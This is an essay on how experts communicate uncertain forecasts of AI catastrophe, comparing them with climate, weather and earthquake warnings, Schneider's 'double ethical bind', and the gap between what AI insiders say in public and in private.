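*Apocalypse now* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) studied what happens when people repeatedly predict dates for disaster. It collected 79 forecasts of climate apocalypse made since 1970. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (Michie, 2021), 48 of these had expired by the end of 2020, all 48 were wrong, and many were stated with no uncertainty about the date.

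A long run of failed forecasts can count against forecasters even if they gave modest probabilities. If 48 independent forecasts each give disaster a 10% chance, the chance that none of the disasters happens is only 0.6% (0.9⁴⁸). But the climate forecasts weren't independent, since many relied on the same ideas. The record of human extinction forecasts will also always look bad because, as Rode told Labroots (2021), truly apocalyptic forecasts "can only ever be observed in their failure".

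Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts which mentioned uncertainty were less visible online, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than other people. Readers are therefore most likely to see the forecasts that express the least doubt. The difference in visibility may be partly because celebrities attract more attention than scientists whatever they say. Rode thinks repeated failed forecasts can undermine trust in the science, which is plausible, but the study measured online attention rather than trust.

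Research on weather warnings offers more direct evidence. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, 354 students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. They saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, which was sometimes a false alarm. More false alarms made the students less willing to follow the advice, but the effect was moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. Students who also saw the probability of freezing followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

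False alarms seem to matter outside the laboratory too. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates. A typical difference in the rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

The students may have trusted the probabilities because a 30% chance of frost is consistent with a warm night, just as a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 is consistent with AGI not arriving by then. But the students saw many forecasts and learned how good they were, whereas the public will see only a few AGI dates pass. In another laboratory game, false alarms hurt firm advice to take precautions more than they hurt probabilities, and giving both worked nearly as well as the better of the two in each situation. Hinton's "maybe a year" was advice to act, given without a probability.

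Using numbers may protect a speaker's credibility less when she thinks something is likely. Jenkins and Harris (2018), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, report that numbers have a clear advantage over words after an "unlikely" event happens, but an inconsistent one for high probabilities. They suggest this is because "unlikely" points listeners towards the event not happening. By this reasoning, an expert who calls AGI by 2030 "unlikely" would gain more by saying "20%" than Lifland and his colleagues would by replacing their "likely in 2027" with "60%".

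### Changing the date

Forecasters may also hesitate to revise a date in public because it makes them look unreliable. The evidence on weather forecasts is mixed. In a 2018 study, people trusted a source more when its successive storm forecasts agreed. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates* (Burgeno, 2022) includes an experiment with snow forecasts in which revisions slightly increased trust, perhaps because they reminded people that the forecast was uncertain. Being wrong reduced trust, though less so when the forecast included a probability. Keeping an outdated date to seem consistent is therefore riskier than changing it.

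Whether a forecaster admits changing a date matters more than the change itself. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complains that Musk had quietly postponed the date by two years. The two claims also describe different abilities, so it is hard to tell how much his view had changed. Kokotajlo has changed his date more often than Musk, but he has published each change, usually with a reason, so readers can judge his reasons.

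A record also shows the direction of a forecaster's errors. If she moves her date earlier after every piece of news, she is probably reacting too slowly, and readers can allow for that.

### What to publish with a date

The mistakes in the coverage suggest that a speaker who publishes a year should also define the event, because "timeline" can refer to AI that automates research, AI that does all white-collar work, loss of control or human extinction. When Lifland wrote in November that humanity might no longer be "in control of our future within 3-12 months", people on X disagreed about what he meant. An OpenAI employee said that some people used such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean something much milder.

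A forecaster should give at least three points from her probability distribution instead of a single year, and say what would make them earlier or later. Alexander, for example, would expect AGI sooner if AI sped up its own development, and later if a shortage of computing power around 2028 held research back. If her dates assume that nobody slows AI down, she should say so, or a successful slowdown will look like a failed forecast. She should also keep her old dates where people can find them.

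A researcher who shared Alexander's view could tell a reporter:

"I think there's a one-in-four chance that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to do 90% of office jobs. I put it at 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, if nobody deliberately slows AI development. If AI starts doing most AI research, I'll move those dates earlier, and if computing power runs short, I'll move them later. Last year my middle date was 2037, and I changed it because AI got better at programming faster than I expected."

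The reporter is most likely to use the first sentence, which includes the probability, the date and the definition. The only year in it that a headline writer could quote on its own is one she has just called unlikely. If the headline is "AI could do most office jobs by 2027" anyway, she can point to the full statement on her own website, as Kokotajlo's group did in January.

Coxon could be right about the danger even if her date is wrong. Marcus thinks she exaggerates what AI will do soon, but he called her account of the companies "disconcerting (and plausible)", according to Talking Points Memo.

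## Honest uncertainty and clear warning

An AI researcher with two minutes on the radio can't explain everything she is unsure about. Listeners may miss the warning if she tries, but leaving out every doubt misleads them. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this problem in 1989, and critics quoted part of his description for years as proof that he was dishonest.

### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

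Schneider told the writer Jonathan Schell, in the October 1989 issue of Discover, that scientists promise to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But as human beings, he said, they also want to prevent a disaster, and for that they need public support and a lot of media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios", along with simple, dramatic statements and "little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he added, "I hope that means being both."

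Critics usually left out that ending. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) mentions a Detroit News editorial that attacked him. The economist Julian Simon gave a more damaging version in *Resources and Population*, a March 1996 column for the American Physical Society's newsletter. Simon wrote that warnings of real trouble help, and that he criticized people for mistaken warnings only if they were willfully ignorant or dishonest. But he knew of no evidence that false warnings of doom do more good than harm, and he used Schneider as his example of someone who knowingly exaggerates.

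| Part of the passage | Schneider in 1989 | Simon's quotation in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists must tell the whole truth, with their doubts | Said it | Left out |
| Scientists "should consider stretching the truth" | Never said it | Added |
| Scary scenarios and little mention of doubts | Said it | Kept |
| This is a "double ethical bind" that no formula can solve | Said it | Left out |
| Each person must balance being effective and being honest | Said it | Kept |
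| "I hope that means being both" | Said it | Left out |

After the issue came out, Simon told the editor that the sentence about stretching the truth was wrong. Schneider replied in the newsletter that even the corrected quotation misrepresented him, and that he had told Simon this during a television debate months earlier.

Even the full passage leaves Schneider open to some criticism. A commenter on Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) read both versions, saw no substantial difference, and thought the original supported unethical behavior. "We have to" could describe what the media demand or what scientists ought to do. Schneider said he meant the media's demands and was criticizing a system that gives nobody enough time. His last line supports that reading, but it only expresses a hope of being both honest and effective, without explaining how.

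His remedies do, at least in part. He advised scientists to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. They should also back up short statements with longer ones, from newspaper articles to books, so that anyone can look up the caveats. When they give a probability, they should explain whether it is objective or subjective and what it is based on. They should also tell people that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while what to do depends on values.

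Carlsmith's estimate is a good example of a short statement backed by a longer one. Someone who hears "about 5%" can look up his six steps and his warning not to rely on the exact figures. The stronger version of the airplane argument is the kind of metaphor Schneider wanted, because its engineers are worried but disagree about the odds. Still, longer documents help only people who read them. Simon misquoted Schneider even though Schneider had published books on climate in 1976 and 1990.

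### Four ways to warn about AI

Researchers who fear an AI catastrophe have proposed at least four ways to be both honest and effective, and each has a good argument behind it.

One option is to state your probability of catastrophe plainly, as Hubinger did. In *Lying is cowardice not strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who worked together at the AI company Conjecture, argue that people who don't do this make honesty harder for everyone else. They had met many people who privately wanted AGI development to stop but publicly backed milder policies that seemed more achievable. As a result, they write, people have often told them that few others share their view. They consider hiding a belief to be lying if it predictably misleads people, even if every sentence is true.

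Several commenters disputed this. Christiano, whom the post criticizes by name, replied that he had never hidden his views. Another commenter guessed his own p(doom) at 35% but thought that well-designed safety rules, with a regulator to enforce them, could bring it below 5%, so he could be very worried and still sincerely oppose an immediate stop. A participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, an online dialogue, agreed that people who keep their beliefs to themselves make honesty harder for others, but thought the accusations of lying and cowardice were wrong. She had once worked at Conjecture, and after moving to Washington she had become more sympathetic to people who work with governments.

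People who state a number also lose control over how others use it. In 2023 the campaign group Control AI sent a truck around London's Parliament Square with a video of Christiano giving his probabilities of an AI takeover and of doom. The back of the truck carried a slogan against "responsible scaling", the kind of policy he supported. The figures were accurate, but passers-by could easily have thought he agreed with the slogan.

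A second approach is to state the conclusion without hedging, as Yudkowsky and Soares did in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scripps News reported that Soares told CNN he considers human extinction the most likely outcome, so a cautious title would have hidden what he thinks. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief and treat it as shameful too, and that they also notice when the remedy doesn't match the danger. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required annual safety reports from AI companies, to be much more explicit about extinction. He asks why people who really thought everyone might die would propose a reporting requirement.

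Soares's evidence is encouraging but limited. Of about seven national security professionals whom he and Yudkowsky asked to endorse the book, five praised it strongly. Most politicians and most people who work in AI declined to comment. The endorsers had agreed to consider a long argument, but most of the public will see only the title. One of the bill's drafters was impressed by the endorsements but still wasn't sure that blunter language would have helped the bill in 2023.

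The title leaves out a condition as well as doubt. Yudkowsky's prediction is about superintelligence built with current methods. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, write that such a title leads readers to expect a book full of evidence. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would be dishonest to borrow the title.

Some speakers refuse to give a probability and explain why they are concerned instead. Listeners can examine these reasons, such as an AI agent's behavior in a test, in a way they can't examine a hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor object to giving a guess the authority of a measurement, and this approach avoids that. But a speaker who has a number in mind misleads people if she lets them think she doesn't. She can avoid this by saying that she has a hunch, that it's higher than she'd like, and that nobody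 should base a law on it.

The remaining option is to give a range and explain its basis. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, considered a scenario in which someone develops extremely powerful AI very soon, and wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. People can see from this that he takes the danger seriously and thinks nobody knows enough to be confident. But a range of 10–90% is almost impossible to prove wrong, and a minister could cite it to support nearly any policy.

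These approaches suit different beliefs. Someone who is nearly certain should sound nearly certain, and someone with only a vague fear shouldn't invent a percentage. People should not choose the approach that gets the most attention and then adjust their beliefs to fit it.

### Hinton's two figures

Hinton's own estimate of the risk is above 50%, but he usually gives 10–20% in public to allow for people who disagree. He can give both sincerely, because he can treat his colleagues' disagreement as evidence that he may be wrong.

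He gives his colleagues' views a lot of weight. If his own figure were 50% and their average were 5%, a final figure of 15% would mean he gave his own view only 22% of the weight (0.22 × 50 + 0.78 × 5 ≈ 15).

The lower figure is better for someone deciding what to do, since it uses more information. But it can mislead people who compare or combine experts' opinions. Suppose a listener averages Hinton's figure with those of two colleagues who both say 5%. She gets 20% if she uses his 50%, but only 10% if he has already lowered his figure to 20% because of their views, since she then counts the colleagues' doubts twice.

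If every expert did the same, experts would also seem to agree more than they do. Here five imaginary experts each move halfway towards the group's mean:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | 2% | 5% | 10% | 23% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| After adjusting | 11% | 12.5% | 15% | 21.5% | 40% | 20% | 15% |

The mean stays the same, but the gap between the highest and lowest answers halves. A journalist who saw only the second row would report that every expert puts the risk above 10%, although two of them would privately say 5% or less.

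So Hinton should give his own view to surveys and others collecting opinions, and both figures to the public. He could say, "My own view is that it's more likely than not, but people I respect think the risk is lower, so I'd plan for 10 to 20%." Headline writers would probably choose "more likely than not". If he has time for only one figure, the lower one is safer, as long as he adds that it takes into account the views of people who disagree with him. Otherwise, listeners will take it for the independent judgement of a man who helped invent the technology.

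He should also use his estimate for the same outcome each time. On BBC radio he gave a 10–20% chance of human extinction, but TechSpot quotes him giving the same range for the chance that AI will "take over".

### Public and private views

Coxon made a more serious accusation in a passage quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for reporters "to sound sensible", but that he hears them admit in private that they are afraid.

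He named nobody, and the support for his claim is mostly indirect. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Marks and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Coxon also made other claims, including that researchers see the hazards and continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Someone could agree with most of Coxon's account without having heard an executive speak more frankly in private.

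Other people report the same pattern. Leahy and Gabe write that many heads of AI companies will admit privately that development should stop in a saner world. Soares describes urging guests at a dinner to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing anyone else said was that AI might help Iranians learn to build nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence could start to wipe people out in as little as three years. All these witnesses want others to take the danger more seriously, so their accounts should be read with some caution, but the accounts come from different settings and are consistent with each other.

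Coxon doesn't think company leaders deny the danger, but he objects to how they talk about it. He told Axios that serious leaders in the industry are "on record" as expecting the potential for human extinction, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

If Coxon is right, the public should assume that insiders are more worried than they sound, but that doesn't mean their p(doom)s are higher than the ones they publish. Someone who calmly tells a reporter "10%" and tells a friend that she is terrified may believe the same thing both times, because a 10% chance of everyone dying is terrifying. Private talk isn't always more accurate either, since someone who says 1% among people who all worry about AI may have to defend that number at length.

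Researchers could anonymously survey AI company employees about the probability of AI catastrophe and compare the answers with what employees say publicly. AI Impacts' surveys probably include too few people from the leading companies to allow this comparison.

Executives can share their own estimates without waiting for a survey. One who privately thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30%, but tells lawmakers only that AI "carries risks like any technology", is misleading the people who most need to know. She can give them her estimate and still argue that her company should continue. Amodei did something similar in September. Paddo notes that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about the remedy, since Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on more capable models and Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training.

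### Too little alarm

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier climate projections with what had happened and concluded that scientists had understated the changes more often than they had exaggerated them. They called this "erring on the side of least drama", and suggested that scientists fear looking emotional or alarmist because their profession values restraint. Schneider's critics had assumed that scientists who want to be heard will exaggerate.

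In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists couldn't yet estimate it reliably. The IPCC noted the omission in its report, but many readers took 59 centimeters as the worst case.

In 2014, Robert Keohane, Melissa Lane and Michael Oppenheimer examined the same decision as an ethical problem. They proposed five principles for scientists who communicate under uncertainty: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about how they reached their conclusions, and clarity about how uncertain those conclusions are. These principles can conflict. The IPCC's range, for example, was precise but left out what people on low-lying coasts most needed to know. Keohane and his colleagues want scientists to choose deliberately between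 the principles when they conflict.

AI researchers could make the same mistake if they reported only the harms they can measure. A forecast of next year's cybercrime losses is easier to defend than any statement about superintelligence, but a minister who sees only the forecast might think cybercrime is the worst that AI can do.

It is less clear whether AI researchers also err towards least drama. Most of them underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is consistent with that tendency, but nobody can check whether their estimates of catastrophe are also too low. Brysse and her colleagues also relied on a limited set of cases, and projections can be too low for reasons other than a fear of drama.

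Officials can also mislead people by trying to calm them. In early 2009, small earthquakes shook the Italian city of L'Aquila for months, and a local technician alarmed residents by claiming he could predict larger ones. On March 31 the government sent a group of experts to meet there. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television reporter that there was no danger. He said the tremors were releasing energy, which made the situation favorable, and he agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Some survivors said their families had usually spent the night outdoors after a tremor, but stayed inside this time because of the reassurance.

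In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter. Judges later cleared the experts but only shortened De Bernardinis's sentence. The case was about what residents had heard before the earthquake, but many newspapers reported that Italy had punished scientists for failing to predict it.

A large earthquake was unlikely that week, but a series of small ones makes a large one more likely than usual, so the reassurance about released energy was wrong. De Bernardinis could have said, "A big earthquake is still unlikely, but it's more likely than normal, and we can't rule it out. If your house is old, it makes sense to go outside after a strong tremor." This takes about 15 seconds to say and would have let people decide for themselves.

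Hubinger's reassurance about AI was more careful, because he limited it to current models and gave a much more worrying estimate for the next decade.

### Is the bind real?

Schneider's dilemma depends partly on what "effective" means. If it means getting people to support a policy, caveats may get in the way. Fischhoff argued in 2007 that scientists should use "nonpersuasive communication" even for matters as urgent as climate change. In his view, they should find out what decisions people face and what those people already believe, supply the facts that would make a difference to those decisions, and test whether people understood. By this standard, a message is effective if people can choose well by their own values, so leaving out an important doubt makes it less effective.

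Fischhoff's approach works best when people have a decision to make. A resident of L'Aquila could sleep outdoors, but a listener who learns about superintelligence can do little except vote, protest or write to a politician. Speakers who want a law will try to persuade people, and they are entitled to. In 2001 Schneider asked at a Stanford seminar whether a "scientific advocate" was a contradiction in terms. Stanford News Service's *Schneider ponders whether scientists should advocate public policy* reports that he thought people had become more tolerant of scientists who advocate, up to a point. Under his rule of separating the odds from the choice, a researcher can both inform and persuade by saying, "I think the chance is about 10%. That's my judgement as a researcher. I also think we should stop, and that's my opinion as a citizen."

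Lack of time is a smaller obstacle than Schneider feared. In only ten words, Hubinger gave his estimate, stated the period it covered and made clear that it was personal. Headline writers removed some of this, but he would have gained nothing by leaving it out himself. The trust experiments also suggest that speakers lose little trust by giving a numerical range, though none of them tested warnings about extinction.

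The conflict is harder to avoid for people who depend on access to politicians. An adviser who tells a senator that AI may kill everyone could lose her next meeting, and then she couldn't help with smaller measures either. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argues that policy groups worry too much about respectability, because most lay people and politicians haven't heard of the danger. He wrote this in February, and far more of them had heard of it after September, which should make the subject less risky to raise.

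An adviser who supports a modest bill doesn't have to hide her p(doom) to seem reasonable. She can tell the senator, "I think there's about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone. This bill only requires safety reports, so it won't solve that, but it would show us which companies are taking the most risks. I'd support much stronger rules if you could pass them."
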